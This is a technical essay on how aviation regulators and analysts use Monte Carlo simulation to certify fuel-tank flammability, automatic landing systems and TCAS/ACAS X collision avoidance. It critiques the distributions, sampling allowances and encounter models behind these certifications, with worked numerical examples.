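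| Flight length | Table of percentages that depends on the aircraft's maximum range |

In the table, 72 per cent of flights by an aircraft with a range of 4,000 nautical miles are shorter than 1,000 nautical miles. For an aircraft with a range of 8,000 nautical miles, the share is still 41 per cent.

The program then uses these values to construct the rest of the flight. It adds 30 to 90 minutes on the ground before the flight, depending on flight length, and 30 minutes after it. It uses the same rate of descent for all aircraft. On flights of more than two hours, it changes the air temperature partway through the cruise, as if the aircraft had flown into another climate.

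The applicant supplies the aircraft's cruising altitude, speed and range, any limit on operating in hot weather, the amount of fuel in the tank during the flight, and evidence of how many flights the aircraft makes a day and how long they last. It also has to show how quickly the tank heats and cools. In the standard model, the fuel starts at the outside temperature and approaches an equilibrium temperature. In a time step of length t, the difference between the two shrinks by a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant that the applicant derives from flight tests or from analysis supported by flight tests. In its draft guidance, *Fuel Tank Flammability Reduction Means*, the FAA asks for inputs that reflect the most severe operating conditions, such as running the maximum permitted number of air-conditioning units. The inputs for the aircraft are therefore pessimistic, while those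 for weather and fuel follow a distribution.

At each step, the program compares the fuel temperature with two limits. At sea level, the lower limit is 10 °F below the flash point, and the upper limit is 63.5 °F above it. Fuel below the lower limit gives off too little vapour to burn, and fuel above the upper limit gives off too much. Both limits fall as the aircraft climbs, the lower by 1 °F every 808 feet and the upper by 1 °F every 512 feet.

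An invented tank would eventually settle 60 °F above the outside temperature, with a time constant of 200 minutes. On an 85 °F day, its fuel reaches about 107 °F after 90 minutes on the ground. With a flash point of 120 °F, the lower limit is 110 °F, so the vapour can't burn until the aircraft climbs through about 2,600 feet. On a 60 °F day, the fuel reaches only 82 °F in the same time, and the vapour would not become flammable until almost 23,000 feet, even if the fuel did not cool during the climb. If the flash point on the 85 °F day were 110 °F, the vapour would become flammable after less than an hour on the ground.

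The program divides the total flammable time on all flights by their total duration, counting each flight from the start of preparation until the last passenger and the cargo have left. Long flights therefore count for more than short ones. If the vapour is flammable throughout a two-hour flight and never on a ten-hour flight, the exposure is 17 per cent, not 50. If internal walls divide the tank, the whole tank counts as flammable whenever any section is.

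### The allowance for sampling error

Two runs of the program give slightly different averages because they draw different flights. An applicant whose tank is just over the limit might pass by luck, so the Code of Federal Regulations sets a lower maximum acceptable result for runs with fewer flights.

This allowance can be compared with the likely error in a simple case. Suppose all flights are equally long and a tank is flammable on one flight in ten, for 30 per cent of that flight. Its average exposure is then exactly 3 per cent. The standard deviation between flights is √(0.1 × 0.3² − 0.03²) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The standard error, or typical error of the simulated average, is this figure divided by the square root of the number of flights.

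| Simulated flights | Highest acceptable result | Margin below 3 per cent, in percentage points | Standard error in the example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.91% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 2.98% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.00% | 0 | 0.01 |

The allowance is about the right size, but it is not strict. With 10,000 flights it equals one standard error, so a tank with a true exposure of 3 per cent would pass about one run in six. An applicant with this tank that ran the program ten times and reported the lowest result would have an 82 per cent chance of passing. To reduce the chance to 5 per cent for a single run, the FAA would have to set the limit at about 2.85 per cent. The error also depends on how the flammable time is spread across flights. If the same tank were flammable throughout 3 per cent of flights and never on the others, the standard error would be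 0.17 percentage points, almost twice the allowance.

These errors matter little in practice because a tank that passes by luck is unlikely to exceed 3 per cent by much, and a longer run reduces them further. However, a longer run does not correct a distribution that differs from real operations.

### Warm days

Under the prescribed distribution, about 12 per cent of flights start at 80 °F or above. A tank could be flammable for 15 per cent of the time on those flights and 1.3 per cent on the others, and its average would still be acceptable:

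0.12 × 15 + 0.88 × 1.3 ≈ 2.9 per cent.

But all three explosions happened on warm days. Appendix M therefore restricts this specific risk as well as the average, with a second limit of 3 per cent that applicants must meet on the warm flights alone, both for the time on the ground and for take-off and climb. If the invented tank were equally flammable in all phases of flight, it would exceed that limit by a factor of five.

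For a tank without an inerting system, exposure can be much higher on warm days than over all flights. A sample output in Summer's manual gives 52.6 per cent on warm days and 13.2 per cent over all flights. These figures are only illustrative, because the output's totals correspond to about ten flights, one of them on a warm day. In the same output, 81 per cent of all flammable time occurred during cruise, which the warm-day limit does not cover. Leaving out cruise is consistent with the three accidents, none of which happened in cruise, but three is a small number.

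Another gap in the limit is that applicants can meet it by counting only flights that leave with a working inerting system. Frontier Airlines asked whether weather would restrict flights with a broken system, and the FAA replied that it would not, because the simulation already accounts for weather. An airline may therefore fly for a limited period without inerting, even on the kind of day when the three tanks exploded. The FAA considers this acceptable because the measures against ignition remain in place and such periods are short.

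### What the fixed distributions gain and lose

The regulator fixes most of the distribution from which flights are sampled, so an applicant cannot pass by assuming a cool climate or a favourable fuel. If two manufacturers report 2 and 4 per cent, they have simulated the same weather and fuel, so the difference comes mainly from their aircraft.

Any mistake in the program also affects every applicant. Earlier versions calculated the descent incorrectly, and Summer reports that the corrections in version 11 raised the result of a test case from 52.90 to 55.45 per cent. The manual lists two corrections that affected the result, one of +2.82 points and one of −0.26. These add up almost exactly to the total change, so the runs probably used the same random draws. If a tank near the limit shifted in the same proportion, its exposure would rise from 2.91 to 3.05 per cent, an increase larger than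 the allowance for sampling error in a run of 10,000 flights.

The main drawback of prescribing the sample is that the result describes a standard fleet, which may differ from the one airlines operate. If the centre of the ground temperature distribution rose by 5 °F, the share of warm flights would increase from 12 to 19 per cent, and the invented tank's average would be 3.9 per cent. For an airline with half its departures in warm weather, the average would be 8.2 per cent. The warm-day limit gives some protection against such a shift, because a tank that meets it has little exposure on the ground and in the climb, however many flights are warm. But it gives none if the warm days themselves become hotter.

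Different routes could raise or lower the result. An airline that flew a long-range aircraft only between continents would have none of the short flights the table assumes. The tank would have longer to heat up on the ground, but also longer to cool at altitude. Boeing asked the FAA to require evidence of actual flight lengths, partly to check the average that the simulation produces, and the FAA agreed.

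The distribution of fuel flash points may matter as much as the inerting system. During the rulemaking, Boeing estimated that raising the standard flash point by 10 °F would reduce exposure about as much as the FAA's proposed equipment. The prescribed average of 120 °F comes from a worldwide survey in 1998 and 1999. In its draft guidance, the FAA says that the distribution also covers fuels with lower flash points that are common in China and Russia, and that every applicant must use it "for consistency". The agency can depart from the distribution if it finds that it does not represent the fuels an aircraft is likely to use. A fuel with a much lower flash point, such as JP-4, would make wing tanks flammable more often, but it could make hot centre tanks flammable less often because their vapour would be too rich to burn.

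The FAA commissioned a peer review of the assessment method in 2006, while preparing the rule. When a commenter later asked the FAA to verify the average flash point, the agency cited the survey, and Appendix N still has the same value.

Appendix M requires manufacturers to report to the FAA on the reliability of inerting systems every six months for at least the first five years of service, and to correct any failures that could push a tank's average above the limit. These reports cover the effects of component failures but need not include the temperatures, routes or fuels that the fleet has encountered.

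## Automatic landing: simulated touchdowns and the wind model

An automatic landing system that is working perfectly can still put an aircraft down in the wrong place if wind, weight and errors in the guidance signal combine badly. Manufacturers must show how rarely this happens using a Monte Carlo simulation, as they do for fuel tank vapour. For landings, the authorities offer several wind models and leave the applicant to choose one and to turn the simulated landings into a probability.

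The result matters most in Category III conditions, when pilots may see less than 1,000 feet along the runway, or not see it at all until they are below 100 feet, and have little time to correct a bad landing. For more than 25 years the American criteria were in Advisory Circular 120-28D, the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999). The part on authorising airlines moved in 2018 to the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018). The FAA cancelled the old circular in May 2026, and the criteria for the aircraft are now in Advisory Circular 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. The European criteria are in EASA's CS-AWO code, mainly in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022).

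### The touchdown box

Both authorities require the aircraft to touch down between 200 feet (60 m) and 2,700 feet (823 m) past the threshold, where the landing runway begins, with its outermost wheels within 70 feet (21 m) of the centreline. On a runway 150 feet wide, that limit is 5 feet from the edge. For most of the limits, EASA sets two acceptable probabilities of a landing falling outside them, one with all conditions varying and one with a single condition at its worst.

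| Event | All variables random (average risk) | One variable at its worst value (limit risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 2,700 ft past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | no limit |
| Touchdown more than 3,000 ft past the threshold | no limit | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outermost wheels more than 70 ft from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its design limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
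| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The FAA uses the same values for average risk. Each limit has its own allowance, so a system could break one or another of them about four times in a million landings and still comply.

That is thousands of times more often than 10⁻⁹, but a landing outside the box is not necessarily a catastrophe. An aircraft that touches down at 2,800 feet on a long runway usually has room to stop. The test for malfunctions is stricter. Any malfunction that would prevent both a safe landing and a go-around (abandoning the approach and climbing away) must be extremely improbable, or extremely remote if a warning lets the pilot intervene. Their exposure time is only the descent from 100 or 200 feet to the runway, which takes less than half a minute.

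The FAA also does not let manufacturers average the risk of automatic landings over all flights. For example, if an airline lands automatically once in a hundred flights, the manufacturer may not divide the risk by a hundred.

### What a hundred real landings can show

The applicant has to vary at least the aircraft's weight, centre of gravity, flap setting and approach speed, the wind and turbulence, the airport's elevation and slope, and the guidance signal. The signal usually comes from an instrument landing system's radio beams, or from satellites with a correcting station at the airport. For satellite guidance, the FAA's model draws the size of the signal error at random for each landing, because the error depends on where the satellites are. The model also adds one sudden jump to every approach, as if a satellite had just dropped out of view.

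A computer simulates the landings, with each variable following its expected distribution. To check the simulator, manufacturers fly real landings, typically about 100 according to EASA, and engineers compare the recorded flight paths and touchdown points with the simulated ones.

A hundred landings inside the box show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of missing it is below about 3 per cent, which is 30,000 times the limit. The rest of the argument depends on the simulator, and small errors in the simulator can have large effects.

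Suppose an aircraft's touchdown points follow a bell curve centred 1,400 feet past the threshold, with a standard deviation of 220 feet. The chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the threshold is then 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the real standard deviation is 10 per cent larger, the chance is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 14 times as high. A standard deviation estimated from a hundred landings is accurate only to within about 15 per cent, so comparing the spread of real and simulated touchdowns could easily miss such an error. Comparing individual landings is a more sensitive test, because engineers can feed the recorded wind into the simulator and see whether it reproduces the flight path.

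When a pilot flies the landing by following guidance on a head-up display, the pilot's performance is another random variable. The FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by pilots of varying experience. If all 1,000 simulated landings succeeded, they would support only a claim that the probability of a miss is below about 0.3 per cent. For displays that are most sensitive to total wind strength, EASA accepts an alternative test that does not estimate a tail probability. Pilots fly 80 simulated approaches in limiting winds from eight directions and must abandon no more than a fifth of them.

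### The wind model

Each simulated landing starts with a steady wind drawn at random. One wind model, which the FAA labels B and EASA labels Number 1, uses winds from about 2,000 landings that British airlines made around the world. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) approximates them with two bell curves. The crosswind averages zero, with a standard deviation of 7 knots. The wind along the runway averages a 7.5-knot headwind, with a standard deviation of 7.3 knots.

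The model then adds wind shear, the change of wind with height. If U is the wind speed at 10 metres, the speed at a height of z metres is

u = 0.43 U log₁₀(z) + 0.57 U.

A 20-knot headwind at 10 metres is therefore about 27 knots at 60 metres. An aircraft descending between those heights loses 7 knots of headwind, and its airspeed falls unless the engines or the flight path compensate.

Finally, the model adds turbulence as random gusts. Their strength at each spatial frequency Ω, in radians per metre, follows the spectrum

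Φ(Ω) = 2σ²L ÷ [π(1 + Ω²L²)].

For horizontal gusts, σ is 15 per cent of the wind speed and L is 183 metres. Half of the variation comes from gusts with a wavelength above about 1,150 metres, which take about 16 seconds or more to pass an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second. Vertical gusts are weaker and much shorter.

The sample of 2,000 landings is small for this purpose. EASA's bell curve puts crosswinds above 20 knots at 0.4 per cent of landings, or about nine in the sample. The FAA's list of accepted probabilities for system safety assessments gives 0.3 per cent and 1 per cent for the same crosswind. EASA's curve puts crosswinds above 25 knots at 0.04 per cent, or less than one landing in the sample, so their frequency comes from the shape of the curve rather than observation. The shear formula leaves out the violent shears of unstable air. Under this model, applicants have to examine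 severe shear separately, using known cases, so it does not enter the average.

Another criticism concerns how rough the simulated air should be. The FAA's model A and its European equivalent, Number 2, have their own formulas for shear and turbulence. When pilots flew simulated Category III approaches with head-up displays, milder conditions proved more representative. The authorities then added a third model, C or Number 3, with vertical gusts about 40 per cent weaker for the same steady wind. Milder air is plausible for these approaches, since dense fog rarely forms in strong wind. But the authorities kept the older models, and the FAA considers model C most appropriate for head-up displays without ruling it out for other systems. An applicant whose system copes badly with turbulence can therefore choose the mildest of the three.

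The published texts also disagree about units. In model A, the strength of vertical gusts is 0.1061 times the wind speed at 20 feet. The FAA measures both in feet per second, so the gusts are 10.6 per cent of the wind speed. EASA uses the same number but measures the wind in knots and the gusts in feet per second, so the gusts are only 6.3 per cent. At least one of the texts presumably has the wrong unit. The discrepancy is about as large as the difference between model A and the FAA's milder model C, where the figure is 6.25 per cent.

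### Average risk and limit risk

EASA's second column limits the risk in rare conditions, which contribute little to the average. The applicant holds one variable at its worst permitted value in every simulated landing and lets the others vary as before. The result is a form of specific risk, and for most of the limits the probability allowed is ten times that allowed for the average.

The invented aircraft can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that on runways with the steepest permitted uphill slope it touches down 300 feet earlier on average, at 1,100 feet, with the same standard deviation. Its chance of landing short there is 2.15 × 10⁻⁵. If one landing in 50 is on such a runway and the rest are on flat ones, the average risk is

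0.98 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.02 × 2.15 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

This is less than half the permitted 10⁻⁶. But the limit risk is 2.15 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the permitted 10⁻⁵, so the aircraft fails. The manufacturer would have to improve the system or restrict it to gentler slopes. Without the second test, an airline that made one landing in ten on such runways could operate the aircraft at an average risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

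EASA has a separate rule for wind. When the applicant holds a wind at its worst value, the acceptable probability is the average value "factored by" the cumulative probability of that wind. Multiplying would make the limit lower in the worst wind than on average, so EASA presumably means dividing by the share of landings with a stronger wind. For a crosswind of 15 knots, which the bell curve puts at 3.2 per cent of landings, the limit would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵. For 20 knots, it would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴. On this reading, the limit risk rises as the wind becomes rarer, and again depends on the wind model.

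The FAA has no general test of limit risk, but it has a stricter one for satellite guidance. A fault in a satellite or in one of the ground station's receivers can shift the guidance by some error E without anyone noticing. For every possible size of E, the applicant must show that

(probability that monitors miss E) × (probability that E puts the aircraft outside the box) < 10⁻⁵.

Small errors do little harm and monitors catch nearly all large ones, so the worst case is an error of intermediate size. The applicant may not reduce the result by arguing that such faults are rare. The claim needs no assumption about how often errors of each size occur, but it still assumes distributions for the wind and the other variables.

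### Estimating a one-in-a-million tail

The direct method is to simulate enough landings to count the misses. *Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing* (Ouellette, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a good estimate of a probability P takes about 10/P samples. For a probability of 10⁻⁶, that is ten million landings, about ten of which would miss, and the estimate would typically be off by about a third. Each test of limit risk at 10⁻⁵ needs another million. Ouellette considers such numbers infeasible for all but the simplest models. However, if each simulated landing took one second, 100 processors would finish ten million in a little over a day.

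It takes less computation to simulate a few thousand landings, fit a curve to the touchdown points and estimate the probability from the curve's tail. ESDU's *Example of statistical techniques applied to autoland touchdown dispersion* demonstrates this with two sets of 1,480 touchdowns, using normal (bell-shaped) and skewed distributions to estimate the chance of landing short or long. A sample of that size will almost never contain a one-in-a-million event, so the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

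Ouellette cites the use of fitted distributions to show that an automatic landing system is airworthy, but objects that aircraft simulation results often do not follow a normal or any other standard distribution. For example, suppose the invented aircraft's touchdown points have a standard deviation of 220 feet on most landings, but 350 feet on the one landing in 20 made in rough air. A single normal distribution fitted to all landings would have a standard deviation of 228 feet.

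| | Fitted bell curve | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Landings more than 500 ft from the average point, out of 1,480 | 42 | 44 |
| Chance of landing more than 2,700 ft past the threshold | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

An analyst who counted the landings 500 feet from the average would have no reason to doubt the curve. But the true chance of landing long is about 800 times the estimate and five times the limit.

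Statisticians have answered this objection by treating the tail separately. *Ultra-low risk assessment under the confirmed compliance of automatic aircraft landing characteristics* (Aleksandrovskaya, Ardalionova and Kirillin, 2016) approximates the tail with a Pareto distribution, which can fall away much more slowly than a bell curve, or with splines, which are curves joined from short pieces. Another option is a deliberately wide bell curve that lies above the simulated data throughout the tail. These methods do not force the tail to match the centre, but they still extrapolate beyond the most extreme simulated landing.

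Ouellette recommends importance sampling, which simulates extreme conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the excess. If the program draws a strong gust 1,000 times too often, each landing with that gust counts for one thousandth. Ouellette applied this to the X-59, NASA's experimental supersonic aircraft, varying 130 quantities at touchdown in only 2,000 simulated landings. With ordinary sampling, only events with a probability above about 1.5 × 10⁻³ would reliably appear in that many runs. Most of the reweighted cases had probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, so estimates around 10⁻⁶ became practical.

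The estimate can be much too low if the program pushes the samples too far towards the extremes, because few of them then fall near the edge of the dangerous region. The weights also come from the assumed distributions, so any error in the wind model would affect an estimate from 2,000 reweighted simulated landings as well as one from ten million ordinary ones.

Neither authority requires a particular one of these methods or sets a minimum number of simulated landings for an automatic system. The fuel tank rule, in contrast, sets a stricter pass mark for smaller samples.

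### Wind limits and airport limits

The flight manual limits the claim to conditions like those simulated. The FAA requires the manual's limitations section to state the wind values used in the statistical analysis, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. Under EASA's bell curves, about one landing in 20 exceeds at least one of these values. The limits also keep the simulation mostly within the range of the data. About 64 of the 2,000 British landings would have had a crosswind above 15 knots, which is enough to estimate how common such winds are.

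These wind limits may apply only when the airline uses the system for low-visibility landings. In good visibility, when crews can see the runway and take over, the FAA imposes no separate wind limit unless the system behaves unacceptably. Crews can therefore use it in winds that the analysis did not cover.

Test pilots should try to land in the full steady wind used in the simulation, but that wind may not occur during the tests. Both authorities can accept as few as four landings in at least 80 per cent of the limit, or 12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind. EASA also requires, among other conditions, that those flights match the simulator well and that the aircraft have control power to spare at the full limit in simulation. It allows three ways of measuring the wind. For a landing with a mean wind of 12 knots and gusts 8 knots above it, the applicant could count the mean alone (12 knots), the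 mean plus half the gust (16) or the mean plus the whole gust (20).

The authorities set explicit limits on extrapolation to high airports, where thin air makes aircraft land faster. After successful tests at sea level, EASA lets the manufacturer use the simulator to extend its claim to airports up to 5,500 feet. Tests at 5,000 feet support a claim up to 8,000, and tests at 9,000 support one up to 10,000. EASA accepts no simulator results as evidence for airports at 11,000 feet or above. There is no comparable limit on extrapolating from a hundred real landings to a probability of one in a million.

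The ground before the runway affects an automatic landing because the system measures its height by radio. Applicants must examine at least a runway with a slope of 0.8 per cent, a hilltop runway with a steep climb before the threshold, and a sea wall with a 6-metre step. The average risk is taken over all the runways where the aircraft may operate. For a single runway, whose slope and elevation are known, EASA accepts the limit-risk values as the standard. An airline based at a difficult airport could therefore face a risk of up to 10⁻⁵ of landing short on every automatic landing there, ten times the certified average.

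## Collision avoidance: risk measured on modelled encounters

When manufacturers simulate automatic landings, they mainly randomize wind, weight and guidance errors. A collision avoidance system has to cope with other aircraft and their crews' reactions. Analysts therefore average its risk over encounters of about a minute in which two aircraft come close.

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, measures their distance and bearing, reads their reported altitude and predicts how closely they will pass. If the predicted distance is dangerously small, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories.

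ACAS X, its successor, looks up the current situation in a table of precomputed scores and issues the advisory with the highest score. Designers compute a score for every advisory in every situation using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of encounters in which each action leads to various next states with assumed probabilities. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. EASA's *Introduction of ACAS Xa for operations in the single European sky* proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace.

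### The risk ratio

Actual collisions are too rare to count, so analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The standard measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC in an encounter, with the system) ÷ P(NMAC in an encounter, without it).

A ratio of 5 per cent means that 5 NMACs happen with the system for every 100 that would have happened without it. Some of those 5 are unresolved, meaning they would have happened anyway. Others are induced, meaning they happened only because the crews followed an advisory.

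### From radar recordings to simulated encounters

Both probabilities depend on which encounters the analysts simulate. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of American radar data. The data covered 24 million flight hours, and a filter picked out 393,077 encounters from them. The model records how often different combinations of altitude, speed, turn and climb occur, and a computer draws new encounters with the same statistics.

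EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the European equivalent. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, collected 12 million flight hours of radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Where the recordings showed that a crew had received an advisory, the analysts removed its effect on the flight path, because otherwise the simulated flights "without" TCAS would have included manoeuvres that TCAS had caused.

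Even 12 million hours contain too few encounters with a real risk of collision. EUROCONTROL therefore based its safety model on 22,876 encounters in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile (926 metres). It then simulated similar encounters in which they passed less than 500 feet apart horizontally. This assumes that when two aircraft pass within half a nautical mile, chance alone determines whether they are 800 metres or 80 metres apart.

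The American study used importance sampling, the method that Ouellette applied to simulated touchdowns. In its model, about 3 encounters in 1,000 end in an NMAC without TCAS. If the analysts had drawn 500,000 encounters at their natural frequency, about 1,500 would have ended in an NMAC without TCAS and only about 24 with it, too few for a precise estimate. They instead chose the miss distances so that about 45 per cent of the encounters started on course to pass within NMAC limits.

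Each simulated encounter then receives a weight, which is its probability in the model divided by its probability in the test sample. The estimate is

P(NMAC) = (sum of the weights of all encounters that end in an NMAC) ÷ (number of simulated encounters).

In an invented example, there are three kinds of encounter, and the analysts simulate 10,000.

| Kind of encounter | Share in real traffic | Share in test | Weight | Chance of NMAC without system | Chance of NMAC with system |
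|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pass far apart | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Close, other aircraft level | 0.9% | 40% | 0.0225 | 30% | 1% |
| Close, other aircraft climbing or descending | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 30% | 9% |

Without the system, the test produces 1,200 NMACs of each close kind. With it, there are 40 against level aircraft and 360 against climbing or descending ones. Dividing 400 by 2,400 gives a ratio of 17 per cent, but the test contains far too many of the difficult encounters. The weights correct for this:

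with the system: 40 × 0.0225 + 360 × 0.0025 = 1.8

without the system: 1,200 × 0.0225 + 1,200 × 0.0025 = 30

The risk ratio is 1.8 ÷ 30, or 6 per cent. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 encounters would average 1.8 NMACs with the system, but the test bases its estimate on 400 NMACs.

If half of all close encounters in real traffic involved a climbing or descending aircraft, the correct risk ratio would be 17 per cent, nearly three times as high, even though the collision avoidance system and the number of NMACs without the system would be the same.

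### How much the published figures vary

Espindle and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones from two other encounter models. One used radar data from southern England and France. The other was a 1984 American model by the research organisation MITRE, last updated in the early 1990s. The table gives the risk ratios for the same software, TCAS version 7.0.

| Encounter model | Both crews follow advisories | One crew ignores them | Other aircraft has no TCAS |
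|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2008 | 1.61% | 9.85% | 12.46% |
| American, MITRE | 2.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| European | 2.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

Changing only the encounter model changes the ratio by a factor of up to 1.4 when both crews respond, and by about 2.5 in the other two columns. One crew's response has a larger effect; changing it alone raises the risk fourfold in the MITRE model, sixfold in the newer American model and almost twelvefold in the European model. The upgrade from version 7.0 to 7.1, which the study was designed to evaluate, lowered the ratio from 1.61 to 1.59 per cent when both crews responded.

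Analysts can still detect such a small improvement because they run both versions on the same encounters. When one crew ignored its advisories, Espindle and colleagues calculated that the upgrade would prevent 187 NMACs per billion flight hours and cause about 6. (Their text gives the ratio of these risks as 3.7, but their own table implies about 30.)

However, which software version has the lower risk ratio can depend on the encounter model. In encounters with aircraft without TCAS, the new software lowered the ratio in the 2008 American model and the European one but raised it from 9.3 to 9.8 per cent in MITRE's. The runs with the two older models tested only one of the upgrade's two changes, so their results are not exactly comparable with those of the 2008 study.

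Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the European and American risk ratios to vertical manoeuvres, which make it harder for TCAS to predict an aircraft's altitude. In the American model, 60 to 75 per cent of aircraft fly level, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European one. This difference cannot explain the whole gap. In the American model, the risk ratio against aircraft without TCAS is 10.8 per cent when those aircraft fly level and 16.1 per cent when they do not, and even the higher figure is well below the European 23.1 per cent.

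Airspace with a lower risk ratio can still have more NMACs per flight hour. The American data contained one encounter every 61 flight hours and the European data one every 430. Multiplying the encounter rate by the chance of an NMAC and the risk ratio gives about 8 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per flight hour in America and 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in Europe, if both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond. The American rate is about six times the European rate, even though the American risk ratio is lower. These figures are not comparable with the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failure conditions, because most NMACs do not end in a collision.

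The American average also combines very different kinds of flying. About half of the recorded flight hours were in Class A airspace, where airliners cruise under air traffic control, but only 1 per cent of the encounters happened there. The encounter rate per flight hour in Class A airspace was therefore about a hundredth of the rate elsewhere.

### The assumed crew

In the standard response model, the pilot reacts to the first advisory after five seconds, accelerates vertically at 0.25 g and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. The only other case in these studies is a pilot who does nothing. According to EUROCONTROL, monitoring shows that some real pilots react too slowly and others too aggressively. Stroeve, of the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have paid too little attention to these differences and to sensor errors.

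The published figures allow a rough estimate for a mixed population of crews. Suppose that each crew follows its advisories with probability q, independently of the other crew and of the kind of encounter. If neither responds, TCAS has no effect and the ratio is 100 per cent. With version 7.0 and the 2008 American model, the average is

q² × 1.61% + 2q(1 − q) × 9.85% + (1 − q)² × 100%.

If 90 per cent of crews respond, the risk ratio is 4.1 per cent, two and a half times the ratio for perfect compliance. If 80 per cent respond, it is 8.2 per cent. With the European figures, the risk ratios are 6.8 and 12.7 per cent.

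A crew that ignores its advisory also makes the other crew's response more dangerous. In the American model, the induced part of the ratio rises from 0.31 to 4.49 per cent, so nearly half of the remaining NMACs would not have happened without TCAS. Designers knew of this problem from the 2002 collision of a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 over Überlingen in Germany, which happened after TCAS failed to reverse its first advisory when the situation changed. One part of version 7.1 corrects that logic.

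The other part of the version 7.1 upgrade replaces the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Monitoring in Europe had found that many pilots who heard the old phrase changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. The simulated pilots either respond correctly or do nothing, so the risk ratio does not include the benefit of making this mistake less common.

### Comparing ACAS Xa with TCAS

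EUROCONTROL ran about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviour, which took three months of computing. Compared with TCAS version 7.1, ACAS Xa reduced collision risk by 16 to 24 per cent when pilots followed their advisories and by about 47 per cent when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS performed slightly better when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

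The comparison used acceptability criteria from SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management. One mandatory criterion was that a new system should issue advisories in nearly all very close encounters, with 95 per cent as the guide value. TCAS did so in 97 per cent and ACAS Xa in 85 per cent. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa anyway, because the missing advisories all concerned aircraft converging very slowly and the simulations showed no harm to safety. It also pointed out that the criteria were meant to guide development. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the decision depend even more on the encounter model.

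EUROCONTROL describes its simulated encounters as equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, 2,500 times as many as the radars recorded. The extra hours reduce only the simulation's random error, and many of the results reach 99 per cent confidence. The model includes no future changes in traffic. EUROCONTROL justified this by noting that, because of the pandemic, traffic in 2022 was similar to that of 2015 and 2016, but this justification holds only while traffic remains similar. The European simulations also left out encounters with more than two aircraft, which account for less than 1 per cent of advisories, because there were too few recordings to model them.

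### Neural networks in place of the table

The full ACAS X table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that the networks had cut storage by a factor of 1,000 with no loss of performance in simulation. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, the researchers also released two simplified imitations, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which most later work has used.

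A network that performs well on average can still make a dangerous error in a rare situation, so researchers also tried to prove properties of the networks mathematically. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of ACAS Xu networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size. The method in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) follows all the states two aircraft could reach, but its example assumes the other aircraft flies level.

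Later verification found real faults. In an example from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), a vertical collision avoidance network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then unsafely advises a descent at the same rate.

### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), store corrections for a network's errors so that the network doesn't have to be perfect. They train networks on every point of the VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS tables, then compare each network's advisory with the table's at every point. Where the two differ, they save the correct advisory in a small lookup table, the safety net. In operation, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

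| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network requires a larger safety net.

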